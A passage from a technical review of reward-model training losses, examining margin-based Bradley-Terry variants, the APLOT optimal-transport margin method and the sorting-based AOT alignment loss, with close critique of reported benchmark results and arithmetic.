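A positive margin m increases the push on every pair, and proportionally more when the gap Δ is larger. It multiplies the push by (1 + e^Δ) / (1 + e^(Δ−m)), which is close to 1 when the gap is very negative and approaches e^m when the gap is large. A margin of 1 multiplies the push by 1.08 at a gap of −2 and by 2.5 at a gap of 3.

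Giving every pair the same margin therefore makes training focus less on hard pairs. Without a margin, a pair with a gap of 0.2 gets 9.5 times the push of a pair with a gap of 3. If both have a margin of 1, the ratio falls to 5.8. If only the harder pair has the margin, it rises to almost 15. Focusing training on hard pairs requires giving them clearly larger margins than easy pairs.

Li and colleagues analyse the gradient for one pair at a time. The push is at least 0.5 until the gap exceeds the margin, and then it fades. They conclude that a larger margin keeps the push strong over a wider range of gaps. That is correct for a single pair, but it would be equally true if the larger margin went to an easy pair.

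A margin also changes what a reward gap means. Suppose 70 percent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The ordinary loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85, which matches the annotators' split because σ(0.85) is 0.70. A margin of 1 on every comparison raises the best gap to 1.43, which corresponds to a probability of 81 percent, and a margin of 3 raises it to 3.29, or 96 percent. The ranking stays the same, but the model is overconfident if the gap is read as a probability.

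Developers can also emphasise particular pairs by weighting their loss instead of subtracting a margin. *AdaJudge* (2026) uses a focal loss, which multiplies each pair's loss by a power of the probability that the model assigns to the wrong order, so that confident, correct pairs count for less. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a loss "with margin", but the margin is a multiplier of 1, 3 or 10 on the whole loss, with the largest value for the pairs furthest apart in quality. On pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently, multiplying by 3 has about the same effect as subtracting a margin of log 3, or 1.1. On pairs that it ranks wrongly, the multiplier still triples the gradient, while subtracting the margin hardly changes it.

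### Margins based on annotators' ratings

The best-known use of margins is in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models. Annotators rated how much better the chosen response was on a four-point scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. The researchers tried two sets of margins for these ratings, a small set (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0). They measured how often the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on held-out pairs.

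| Annotator's rating | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| Average | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The average gain is half a point. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 batches of annotations, so the sampling error of each average is at least 0.4 points. Testing every model on the same pairs makes the differences between models somewhat more precise, but the gain is still small. The pattern across the rows is more informative, because the gains are largest where annotators saw the clearest difference between responses.

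As a side effect, the margins pushed reward scores on the test set towards two clusters, one high and one low, and larger margins made the split more pronounced. Meta's researchers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the reward distribution.

Meta later dropped the margin. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its benefit shrank as preference data grew. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that using preference strength has not become standard practice, and that most developers keep only which response won.

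Ratings also come on different scales. *UltraFeedback* (2023) trains its reward model with a margin equal to the difference between two responses' annotated scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 because mismatched scales between datasets could make training unstable. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) includes an explicit scaling coefficient on the margin in the same kind of loss. A margin only has meaning relative to the typical reward gap, so someone has to choose its scale.

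### Margins for easy pairs or hard pairs

Meta gave the largest margins to the pairs that annotators found easiest to separate. Li and colleagues instead aim to give the largest margins to pairs that are hard for the model to separate.

Meta's researchers treat the margin as information about quality, so a much better answer should get a much higher score. They also point out that annotators agree more often on distinct pairs, and that accuracy on those pairs matters most for the quality of the final chatbot. Li and colleagues instead use the margin to allocate training effort, arguing that the model has already learned the easy pairs and that widening the score gaps within them leads to overfitting.

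Whether a hard pair should get a large margin depends on why it is hard. A large margin suits two solutions that differ only in a wrong final number, but on a near-tie it trains the model to score two almost equally good responses far apart. These cases can't be distinguished by text similarity or a small reward gap, but annotators can distinguish them if they are able to mark a pair as "negligibly better".

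Several methods estimate margins without asking annotators for ratings. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) sets them from a calculated preference strength for each pair, again with larger margins for stronger preferences. Used alone on strong-preference data, these margins brought only minor gains, which the researchers attribute to the large differences already present in that data. Adding a margin to all the data helped more. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts the margin according to the reward model's confidence, and warns against penalising subtle differences in quality too heavily. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) applies adaptive margins to role-play dialogue, where the distance between chosen and rejected responses varies widely. Adaptive margins therefore don't require optimal transport. APLOT differs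 from these methods in making each margin depend on the other pairs in the mini-batch.

### APLOT's training loop

At each step, APLOT computes a margin μᵢ for every pair in the mini-batch from the transport plan and its costs. The loss is the average of

−log σ( r(xᵢ, yᵢ₊) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ₋) − μᵢ )

over the mini-batch, and one gradient step updates the model. The next mini-batch gets new margins from the updated scores and embeddings. As the model learns to separate responses, the reward part of the cost shrinks and the margins tend to fall. The similarity part need not shrink, so a pair of near-paraphrases can keep a margin even after the model has learned to rank it confidently.

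Li and colleagues don't specify whether the gradient passes through the margin. If the code treats μᵢ as a constant, responses from other pairs affect only how strongly the loss separates the two responses in an annotated pair. If the gradient does pass through, the model could also reduce its loss by shrinking the margin, either by raising the chosen response's score relative to rejected responses to other prompts or by making their embeddings less similar. The loss would then train the model directly on comparisons that no annotator made.

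With the plan held fixed and g = 0.5, this extra effect is weak. Raising a chosen response's score by a small amount lowers its margin by at most 0.125/N times that amount, where N is the number of pairs in the transport problem. For 128 pairs, that limit is less than a thousandth of the direct effect on the reward gap. If the code multiplied the margins by N, the limit would be an eighth of the direct effect.

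### The size of the margin

No margin can exceed 1/N, so a margin's effect on training depends heavily on how many pairs share one transport problem. The table gives the largest possible margin and the push it would produce on a pair with a reward gap of 1. Without a margin, the push on such a pair is 0.269.

| Pairs in the transport problem | Upper limit of the margin | Push at a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
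| 128 | 0.008 | 0.270 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.275 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.294 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 |

If the plan covers the full batch of 128, each pair's push changes by at most 0.8 percent, whatever its reward gap. An adaptive margin is meant to create differences between pairs, and those differences would be even smaller.

The plan might cover fewer pairs. Li and colleagues list four GPUs for training the reward model, and developers commonly split a large batch across GPUs and then into smaller pieces that fit in memory. If each GPU solved its own transport problem with 32 pairs, the margins could reach 0.031. With one pair at a time, the transport problem would be trivial, and the margin would equal that pair's own cost. The code might also multiply the margins by N, making each one an average cost between 0 and 1. The published formulas and pseudocode don't include this factor,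 so the scale of the margins remains uncertain.

The experimental results suggest that the margins were larger than the formulas imply for 128 pairs, or that something else in the training affected the results. Li and colleagues report that accuracy falls when the balance weight g is too high or too low. But if the plan covered the full batch, moving g from 0 to 1 would change a margin by less than 0.008, which should make no visible difference to accuracy. They also report that APLOT learns much faster than the ordinary loss, which a change of under one percent in the push can't explain.

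### Results with a small model

The main experiment used gemma-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained it on 40,000 preference pairs drawn at random from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets. They used LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights and leaves the original model fixed. They measured performance on the same kind of data with test pairs from Unified-Feedback, and generalisation with HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), MT-Bench (expert judgements of responses from six models) and RewardBench.

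All the baselines come from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GRM. This method adds a second training objective, such as DPO or supervised fine-tuning, to keep the reward model's internal representations from degrading.

| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
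| Bradley-Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with fixed margin | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 66.1 |
| Ensemble of reward models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| GRM with DPO | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| GRM with supervised fine-tuning | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| APLOT | 73.8 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 73.2 |

On RewardBench, APLOT scores 97.2 for chat, 42.5 for hard chat, 80.8 for safety and 72.2 for reasoning. These scores average 73.2, but Li and colleagues print 74.1. A different averaging method doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the baselines' printed averages match their category scores. With the corrected average, APLOT still leads the best baseline, but by 2.4 points rather than 3.3.

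On Unified-Feedback, APLOT beats plain Bradley-Terry training by 5.0 points. The test set has about 1,000 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The choice of test pairs probably can't explain the 5-point difference, but it could explain much of APLOT's 2.3-point lead over the best GRM result.

Copying the baselines is a larger problem because APLOT's result may reflect a different random sample of 40,000 pairs, a different learning rate or a different number of passes over the data. Li and colleagues give the learning rate as 4 × 10⁻⁵ in the text but 2 × 10⁻⁶ in their table of settings. Training a plain Bradley-Terry model with the same code, sample and settings would isolate the effect of the margin, but this experiment doesn't include that run.

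The fixed-margin baseline is another reason for caution. Li and colleagues give its margin as 1.0, more than a hundred times the limit for a full-batch APLOT margin, yet it improved accuracy on Unified-Feedback by only 0.8 points. Yang and colleagues concluded that neither the fixed-margin loss nor label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels, consistently improved on the plain loss. APLOT's much smaller margins would have to be distributed across pairs remarkably well to gain 5 points.

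APLOT's scores by RewardBench category don't show a special strength on similar responses either. About 60 percent of its gain over Bradley-Terry comes from safety, where APLOT scores 80.8 and Bradley-Terry 59.9. GRM with DPO reaches 77.9 there without any margin. On hard chat, which includes trick questions and responses that differ subtly, APLOT scores 42.5 and GRM with DPO 42.1, both below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

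### Results with larger models

Li and colleagues also trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork preference dataset, which has about 80,000 pairs, and again took the comparison scores from other papers. This version of APLOT averages 92.1 on RewardBench. The closest plain Bradley-Terry baseline in the table, Llama-3.1-BT-RM-8B, averages 91.8, so APLOT's lead is only 0.3 points, compared with 8.7 points for the small model. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model of the same size from the project that released the dataset, averages 92.5.

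They then continued training the Skywork reward model with APLOT's loss. The published table gives an average of 94.4, but the category scores of 93.9, 89.0, 93.2 and 97.4 average 93.4. The improvement over the original model is therefore 0.9 points rather than the 1.9 implied by the printed average. Scores for hard chat, safety and reasoning rose, while the score for ordinary chat fell from 95.8 to 93.9. Li and colleagues report no run that continued training for the same time with the ordinary loss, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

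RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors and avoid style bias, so it suits APLOT's purpose better. APLOT averages 71.6 when trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 71.9 when trained from the Skywork model, compared with 70.1 for the original Skywork model. (The printed averages are 71.68 and 72.10.) The gains are about 3 points each in chat and mathematics. Accuracy on code doesn't improve, at 54.2 for both versions and 54.5 for the original.

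A separate training run on 40,000 Skywork pairs tracked validation accuracy over two passes. APLOT exceeded 90 percent within the first half-pass and later passed 94 percent, while the other losses levelled off between 88 and 92 percent. Li and colleagues cite no outside source for these baselines, so they probably trained them in the same setup, which makes this comparison better evidence for the method than the copied tables. Any sizeable positive margin increases the gradient from every pair, so part of the faster learning could come from larger updates. Tuning the learning rate separately for each baseline would test this.

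### Flipped labels

To test robustness to annotation errors, Li and colleagues corrupted 20 percent of the labels in a set of 20,000 Skywork pairs.

| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 71.5 | 72.9 | 72.7 | 72.4 |
| Fixed margin | 70.4 | 77.6 | 73.9 | 74.0 |
| Label smoothing | 70.6 | 76.6 | 71.3 | 72.8 |
| PosReg, a regularised variant | 71.1 | 79.2 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
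| APLOT | 71.8 | 81.8 | 74.9 | 76.2 |

APLOT has the best average, but most of its lead over Bradley-Terry comes from HHH-Alignment. The accuracies in that column all match multiples of 1/192 after rounding, which suggests that the test has 192 pairs. If so, APLOT's 8.9-point lead there is a difference of 17 pairs, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points. APLOT leads Bradley-Terry by 0.3 points on Unified-Feedback. PosReg's average is within about a point of APLOT's, and its MT-Bench score is slightly higher.

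Even a fixed margin might help here, because it reduces the influence of mislabelled pairs relative to correctly labelled ones. Suppose a mislabelled pair has a gap of −2 and a correctly labelled pair has a gap of 2. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient for the mislabelled pair is 7.4 times as large as for the correct one. A margin of 1 on both reduces the ratio to 3.5, because the mislabelled pair's gradient is already close to its maximum and can grow little. APLOT aims to give larger margins to pairs with small or negative gaps, which would weaken this benefit, since many mislabelled pairs have such gaps. The test doesn't separate the two effects, because Li and colleagues don't report which margins the flipped pairs received.

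### Using the reward model to improve responses

Accuracy on held-out pairs matters mainly because developers use reward models to choose responses or to train language models. Best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring of N responses to a prompt. A larger N yields more good responses, but also more whose scores are mistakenly high. If the reward model is weak, increasing N may therefore make the selected response worse.

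Li and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on 40,000 Skywork pairs. For each of 300 prompts, they used these models to pick the best of up to 405 responses from the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. A stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, judged the selected responses. Those selected with APLOT kept improving as the number of candidates grew to 405. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the responses selected using several of the other losses stopped improving or got worse beyond about 19 candidates.

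This is encouraging because it tests the mistakes that matter in use. However, the judge is another reward model from the same project as the training data, so it could share some of APLOT's errors. But the other losses in the comparison had the same training data and judge.

The final experiment used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an 8-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 samples. Across nine benchmarks, the starting model averaged 55.7. Training with the Skywork reward model raised this to 56.9, and training with APLOT raised it to 58.6. Over 40 percent of APLOT's lead comes from one coding benchmark, HumanEval, where the APLOT version scored 63.4 and the Skywork version 57.3. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, the APLOT version scored 3.2 points lower.

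Li and colleagues describe PPO training on two language models but give benchmark results for only one. They also compare APLOT with a finished reward model, although a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on the same pairs would have been a closer control. The result shows that an APLOT reward model can be useful in reinforcement learning, but it is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from its margins.

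## Comparing whole reward distributions by sorting

APLOT uses a transport plan to set margins inside a pairwise loss. Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT; Melnyk et al., NeurIPS 2024) uses the transport cost itself as the loss. Like DPO, AOT trains the language model directly. It scores each response by its log-ratio, which is the implicit reward without the factor β.

DPO compares each chosen response with the rejected response in its pair. AOT pools the log-ratios of all chosen responses into one distribution and those of all rejected responses into another, then trains the model to raise the chosen distribution above the rejected one.

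### First-order stochastic dominance

The quantile of a distribution at level p is the smallest value that has at least a share p of the distribution at or below it. The median, for example, is the quantile at level 0.5. If U stands for the scores of chosen responses and V for the scores of rejected ones, U dominates V in the first order when

Q_U(p) ≥ Q_V(p) for every p between 0 and 1

where Q_U(p) and Q_V(p) are the two quantiles at level p. The weakest chosen responses must score at least as high as the weakest rejected ones, the middling as high as the middling, and the best as high as the best.

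Dominance is a stricter condition than a higher average. Chosen scores of 0 and 10 have a higher average than rejected scores of 1 and 2, but don't dominate them, because the lowest chosen score is below the lowest rejected score. Dominance is weaker than DPO's condition that every chosen response outscores the rejected response it is paired with. DPO's condition implies dominance, but dominance can also hold when many pairs are in the wrong order.

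A condition that either holds or fails gives gradient descent nothing to work with. Melnyk and colleagues therefore replace it with an average penalty over all the quantiles,

L = ∫₀¹ h( Q_U(p) − Q_V(p) ) dp

where h is a convex function that is large when its input is negative. They mostly use the logistic penalty h(z) = log(1 + e^(−βz)). With β = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the gap between two quantiles instead of the gap between two responses to one prompt.

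### Why sorting solves the transport problem

A mini-batch contains n chosen responses with scores u₁ to uₙ and n rejected responses with scores v₁ to vₙ. Let u₍ᵢ₎ be the i-th smallest chosen score and v₍ᵢ₎ the i-th smallest rejected score. Quantile gaps are then differences between scores of equal rank, and the loss becomes

L = (1/n) Σᵢ h( u₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₎ )

Computing this takes two sorts and an average. The link to transport comes from a theorem that Melnyk and colleagues take from a textbook by Filippo Santambrogio. When h is convex, L equals the lowest possible transport cost between the two sets of scores, with the cost matrix

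Cᵢⱼ = h( uᵢ − vⱼ )

If h is strictly convex, as the logistic penalty is, matching by rank is the only optimal plan, apart from swaps between tied scores.

To see why, consider two scores on each side, with u₁ ≤ u₂ and v₁ ≤ v₂. Matching by rank gives the gaps u₁ − v₁ and u₂ − v₂, while crossing the matches gives u₁ − v₂ and u₂ − v₁. Both pairs of gaps have the same total, but the crossed gaps are at least as far apart. When the total is fixed, moving two values further apart never lowers the average of a convex function over them, so crossing never lowers the cost. In a longer list, undoing crossed matches one at a time leads to the sorted order.

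AOT's cost matrix contains only reward gaps, without APLOT's similarity term, so the near-identical refusals about poison and soap are paired only if their scores happen to have the same rank. In return, AOT needs no embeddings or Sinkhorn iterations, and sorting takes almost no time compared with running a language model.

### Comparison with the pairwise loss

Suppose a model gives two annotated pairs the scores (1, 2) and (3, 0), with the chosen response's score first. It ranks pair 1 incorrectly and pair 2 correctly by a wide margin. After sorting, the chosen scores are 1 and 3, and the rejected scores are 0 and 2. With the logistic penalty and β = 1, the two losses compare as follows.

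| | Pairwise loss | Sorted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | −1 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Mean loss | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Push on the responses in pair 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Push on the responses in pair 2 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The chosen scores exceed the rejected ones by 1 at each quantile, so they already meet AOT's dominance condition. The pairwise loss concentrates almost all of its gradient on the pair that is in the wrong order, while the sorted loss gives all four responses gradients of equal size.

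The sorted loss is lower here, and in general it can never be higher. Matching every chosen response with its own rejected partner is one of the permitted transport plans, and its cost is exactly the pairwise loss with the same h. The sorted loss is the minimum over all permitted plans, so

(1/n) Σᵢ h( u₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₎ ) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ h( uᵢ − vᵢ )

If h is strictly convex, the two are equal only when the annotated pairs are already matched by rank, with the highest-scoring chosen response paired with the highest-scoring rejected one, the second-highest with the second-highest, and so on.

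Every matching has the same average gap, because each score appears exactly once, so by convexity no matching can have a loss below h(average gap). In the example, the average gap is 1 and sorting reaches this minimum, with a loss of h(1). Rematching by rank therefore keeps the average gap the same and removes as much as it can of the variation around it, which is what distinguishes a pair in the wrong order from the others.

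The chosen scores can dominate the rejected scores at every quantile even when almost every pair is in the wrong order. In a batch of 35 pairs, let the chosen scores be 1, 2, ..., 35 and the rejected scores 0.5, 1.5, ..., 34.5. The chosen scores are then higher by 0.5 at every quantile. But if the chosen response with score 1 is paired with the rejected response with score 1.5, 2 with 2.5, and so on up to 34 with 34.5, those 34 pairs are in the wrong order. Only the remaining pair, 35 with 0.5, is in the right order. Real batches won't look like this, but the loss alone doesn't rule it out.

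### When to give up the pairs

Discarding the pairs is a drawback when they exist and are reliable. An annotator who compares two answers to the same question holds its difficulty, subject and expected length fixed, while pooled scores mix questions that differ in all three. The language model also has to answer each prompt well, and a strong chosen answer to one prompt doesn't make up for a bad answer to another.

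Pooling also brings back the problem of prompt-dependent constants. Adding 10 to both scores in pair 1 above gives (11, 12) and (3, 0). The pairwise loss stays at 0.68, but the sorted loss rises from 0.31 to 0.68, because the two pairs' scores are now so far apart that matching by rank reproduces the annotated pairs, with gaps of 3 and −1. Similar shifts probably occur in practice, since a log-ratio is a sum over tokens and long responses can have much larger values than short ones. Where scores differ more between prompts than within them, AOT on pooled scores will behave more like DPO than the small example suggests.

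The case for pooling is strongest when the data is unpaired, because pooling then discards no pairing information. For example, a company may have users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single responses, which AOT can use but DPO can't.

Noisy labels are a less clear case. Suppose a batch has three correctly labelled pairs with chosen and rejected scores of (4, 0), (5, 1) and (6, 2), and a fourth pair with scores of (1, 5) whose label is reversed. Under the pairwise loss, the mislabelled pair gets a push of 0.98, which is 95 percent of the total. Under the sorted loss, its "chosen" response is matched with the rejected score of 0 and its "rejected" response with the chosen score of 6. Each gets a push of 0.27, which is 43 percent of the total across the chosen or rejected responses respectively. The mislabelled pair still pushes in the wrong direction, but it no longer dominates the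 update.

The numbers would be the same if the fourth label were right and the model had made a bad mistake, and the reduced push would then slow the correction. AOT therefore softens the effect of label noise without detecting it. Sorting also keeps the bad data in. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that, in general, a transport plan that must move all the mass also has to match the corrupted samples.

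### A version for paired data

Melnyk and colleagues also offer a version of AOT that keeps the pairs. DPO's condition is that the chosen response's log-ratio should be at least as large as the rejected one's. Rearranged, it reads

log( π(y₊ | x) / π(y₋ | x) ) ≥ log( π₀(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x) )

The left side is the trained model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one, and the right side is the reference model's preference. Paired AOT computes both for every pair in the batch and trains the model so that its preferences, U, dominate the reference model's, V. The sorting and the penalty are the same as before. Comparing each pair's u with its own v would give the DPO loss, so paired AOT can't have a higher loss than DPO either.

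This version loses much less information. Each u comes from two responses to the same prompt, so every update raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Sorting affects only the size of each update. Prompt-dependent constants cancel, as in DPO.

Paired AOT can still fail to prioritise a pair whose correct preference has weakened, as the scores from the earlier example show. The trained model's preferences are 1 and 3, and the reference model's are 2 and 0. Training has therefore weakened a correct preference from 2 to 1 in pair 1 and raised the preference from 0 to 3 in pair 2. DPO concentrates on pair 1. Paired AOT pushes both pairs equally because, after sorting, each of the trained model's preferences exceeds the matching reference preference by 1.

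Both versions of AOT start out the same as DPO. Before the first update, the trained and reference models are identical, so every gap in log-ratios is zero, every push is the same, and the matching makes no difference. Melnyk and colleagues set β to 0.01, so a gap must reach about 110 before the push falls to half its starting size. The methods therefore diverge only as the gaps grow large and uneven.

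### The training loop

For unpaired data, one update goes as follows.

1. Draw b chosen responses and b rejected responses, each with its own prompt.
2. Compute the log-ratio of every response under the trained and reference models.
3. Sort the chosen log-ratios and the rejected log-ratios separately.
4. Subtract the lists rank by rank, apply h to each difference and take the average.
5. Compute the gradient with the current order held fixed, and update the model.

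For paired data, step 2 computes the two models' preferences for each pair, and step 3 sorts them. Melnyk and colleagues implemented the method by adding a few lines to an existing DPO program.

Holding the order fixed in step 5 gives the correct gradient except at ties, because a small enough change in the scores doesn't change their order. Melnyk and colleagues still list as a caveat that the gradient doesn't pass through the sorting itself. As an alternative, they use soft sorting, which replaces the exact order with a blurred one, much as entropic regularisation blurs a transport plan.

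Soft and exact sorting gave similar results when Merlinite-7B was fine-tuned with each and another language model judged its answers. Soft sorting gave a win rate of 44.3 percent with paired AOT and 48.4 percent with unpaired AOT, while exact sorting gave 43.8 and 49.2 percent. The code sets the strength of the blur in soft sorting to 0.1, which is tiny beside log-ratios that differ by tens or hundreds, so the two methods probably gave almost the same order for most of the training.

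### Choosing the penalty

With the most literal penalty, h is 1 when a quantile gap is negative and 0 otherwise, so the loss is the share of quantiles at which dominance fails. This loss has no useful gradient because a large violation adds the same amount to it as a small one.

The hinge penalty, max(0, −z), is proportional to the size of the violation. The total penalty is the Wasserstein-1 distance from the chosen distribution to the nearest distribution that would dominate the rejected one. The gradient is as large for small violations as for large ones, so training keeps reducing small violations until they disappear. Squaring the hinge gives the squared Wasserstein-2 distance instead. Its gradient shrinks with the violation, and Melnyk and colleagues warn that training could end with many small violations and no quantile at which the chosen distribution is clearly ahead.

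The penalties used in training keep widening the gaps after dominance holds. The logistic penalty does so at any gap size, but less strongly as the gap grows. The shifted squared hinge, max(0, β − z)², stops at a gap of β. The least-squares penalty (β − z)², which was also tried, penalizes gaps above β as well as below it.

Because the logistic penalty keeps falling as a quantile gap grows past zero, a lower loss doesn't always mean that a model is closer to dominance. With β = 1, gaps of −0.1 and 5 violate dominance but have a mean loss of 0.38, while gaps of 0.1 and 0.1 satisfy it and have a mean loss of 0.64. The logistic version of AOT is best understood as a dominance-inspired loss on quantile gaps.

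In the experiments, the logistic penalty beat least squares and the squared hinge, all with β = 0.01. The comparison is unfair because β has different roles in these penalties. In the logistic penalty it sets the scale, and at this value the penalty still pushes hard at quantile gaps of 100. In the squared hinge it is the gap at which the push stops, here just 0.01. A fair test would tune β separately for each penalty.

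### How many examples AOT needs

AOT compares single numbers, so it avoids the difficulty of estimating transport distances in many dimensions. Melnyk and colleagues prove that when a model minimises the sorted loss on n training examples, its expected loss on the underlying distributions is at most a constant times 1/√n above the lowest achievable loss. Halving this bound takes four times as much data.

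The proof has three conditions:

- The penalty h is convex, bounded and has a limited slope over the range of possible gaps.
- The log-ratios are bounded, which developers can enforce by clipping them.
- The model has a bounded set of parameters, and the log-ratios change smoothly with them at a limited rate.

For the expected violation itself to shrink to zero, some parameter setting must also achieve dominance, and h must be the squared hinge, max(0, −z)². The logistic penalty that Melnyk and colleagues use doesn't qualify because it stays positive even when dominance holds.

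The guarantee is less useful in practice than the rate suggests. The constant in the proof grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters. With ten million trained parameters and 60,000 examples, the square root of their ratio is about 13, which is far too large for the bound to predict how a real model behaves. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best parameters and sorts all n examples together, whereas real training sorts one mini-batch at a time.

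A separate theorem shows that the gradient of the sorted loss becomes unbiased as the mini-batch grows, under conditions that include bounded log-ratios, distributions without repeated values, and a penalty whose slope changes gradually. In a small batch the gradient is biased, and on paired data the bias is towards DPO. With one pair in the batch there is nothing to sort, so both versions of AOT reduce to DPO. Larger batches offer more possible matches, so the average sorted loss falls from the DPO loss towards the loss on the full distributions.

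### Results on AlpacaEval

Melnyk and colleagues ran their main experiment on Merlinite-7B, a version of the open model Mistral-7B that its developers had fine-tuned on synthetic instructions. They trained it on more than 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, using LoRA on eight H100 GPUs, which took about an hour per run. Besides DPO, they compared AOT with two other methods:

- KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, handles unpaired data by comparing each response's reward with the average reward of the opposite group. AOT uses every quantile of the opposite group instead of its average.
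- IPO, or Identity Policy Optimisation, replaces DPO's logistic loss with least squares.

The main test was AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the tested model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers from GPT-4. The table gives win rates in percent. GPT-4 judged one set of results, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which costs less to run, judged the rest, including four repeats of training and evaluation with different random seeds.

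| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Llama 3 as judge | Llama 3, four runs (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOT, unpaired | 31.3 | 48.4 | 48.1 ± 0.35 |
| AOT, paired | 29.9 | 44.3 | 46.8 ± 1.48 |
| IPO | 27.7 | 43.1 | 45.7 ± 1.56 |
| DPO | 27.4 | 36.8 | 39.2 ± 2.35 |
| KTO | 24.9 | 35.7 | 33.8 ± 1.23 |
| Merlinite-7B before training | 17.1 | 28.8 | 28.8 |

According to the AOT paper, 31.3 percent was the best result for a model of this size on the AlpacaEval leaderboard on 22 May 2024. Most of the improvement doesn't depend on sorting, because DPO achieves 10.3 of the 14.2 points that unpaired AOT gains over the untrained model. With GPT-4 as judge, AOT leads DPO by 3.9 points. Each win rate is based on 805 questions and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so this result alone is only moderately convincing.

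The repeated runs are stronger evidence. In them, unpaired AOT leads DPO by 8.9 points, several times the variation between runs. It leads IPO by only 2.4 points, and paired AOT's 1.1-point lead over IPO could be due to chance. IPO differs from DPO only in the shape of the penalty, so with this model, changing the penalty brought most of the benefit that sorting did.

Melnyk and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other models of seven or eight billion parameters, with Llama 3 as judge.

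| Model | AOT, unpaired | AOT, paired | DPO | IPO | KTO | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 24.4 | 17.9 | 15.5 | 12.6 | 5.6 |
| Starling-LM-7B-alpha | 34.4 | 30.4 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 27.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 35.8 | 33.6 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 28.5 | 25.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 34.3 | 32.8 | 28.8 | 28.4 | 27.4 | 25.6 |

Both versions of AOT are ahead on every model, and this consistency is the best evidence for the method. Unpaired AOT beats DPO by 2.7 to 5.8 points on these four models, but paired AOT beats it by only 0.5 points on Llama 3.

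More surprisingly, the unpaired version did better than the paired one on four of the five models, even though it ignores the pairing in UltraFeedback. One possible reason is that mislabelled or ambiguous pairs have less influence. Another is that mixing responses from different prompts acts as a kind of regularisation, however the responses are matched. Matching rejected responses to chosen ones at random would separate these explanations, but Melnyk and colleagues don't report that experiment.

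The AOT paper also plots the quantiles of the log-ratios on held-out pairs. The gap between chosen and rejected quantiles is larger for AOT than for DPO or KTO at every level. AOT trains on this gap, so the result shows that the optimisation worked but isn't independent evidence of better answers. The paper doesn't report the share of held-out pairs that each model ranks correctly, which would be more useful because the sorted loss might lower it.

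The judge is another source of doubt, because Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* carries a warning that GPT-4 may favour longer outputs, and Melnyk and colleagues report no response lengths. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025) reports a later test on a model with half a billion parameters, in which AOT was 1.5 points ahead of DPO on the raw win rate but level with it after correcting for length.

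### Results on other benchmarks and unpaired data

Sorting made no visible difference on six standard tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. The Merlinite model averaged 61.4 before training, 65.0 after paired AOT, and 64.8 after each of unpaired AOT, DPO and KTO. AOT did better only on answer quality, as rated by another language model.

The experiments on unpaired data matter more for the method's main selling point. Melnyk and colleagues used about 35,000 responses from HelpSteer and more than 300,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset from Peking University. They added up each response's ratings and labelled the response chosen if the sum was above the median and rejected if it was below. These labels compare responses across prompts, but they are based on ratings that people gave, so they avoid the problem of missing labels in APLOT's cross-prompt comparisons.

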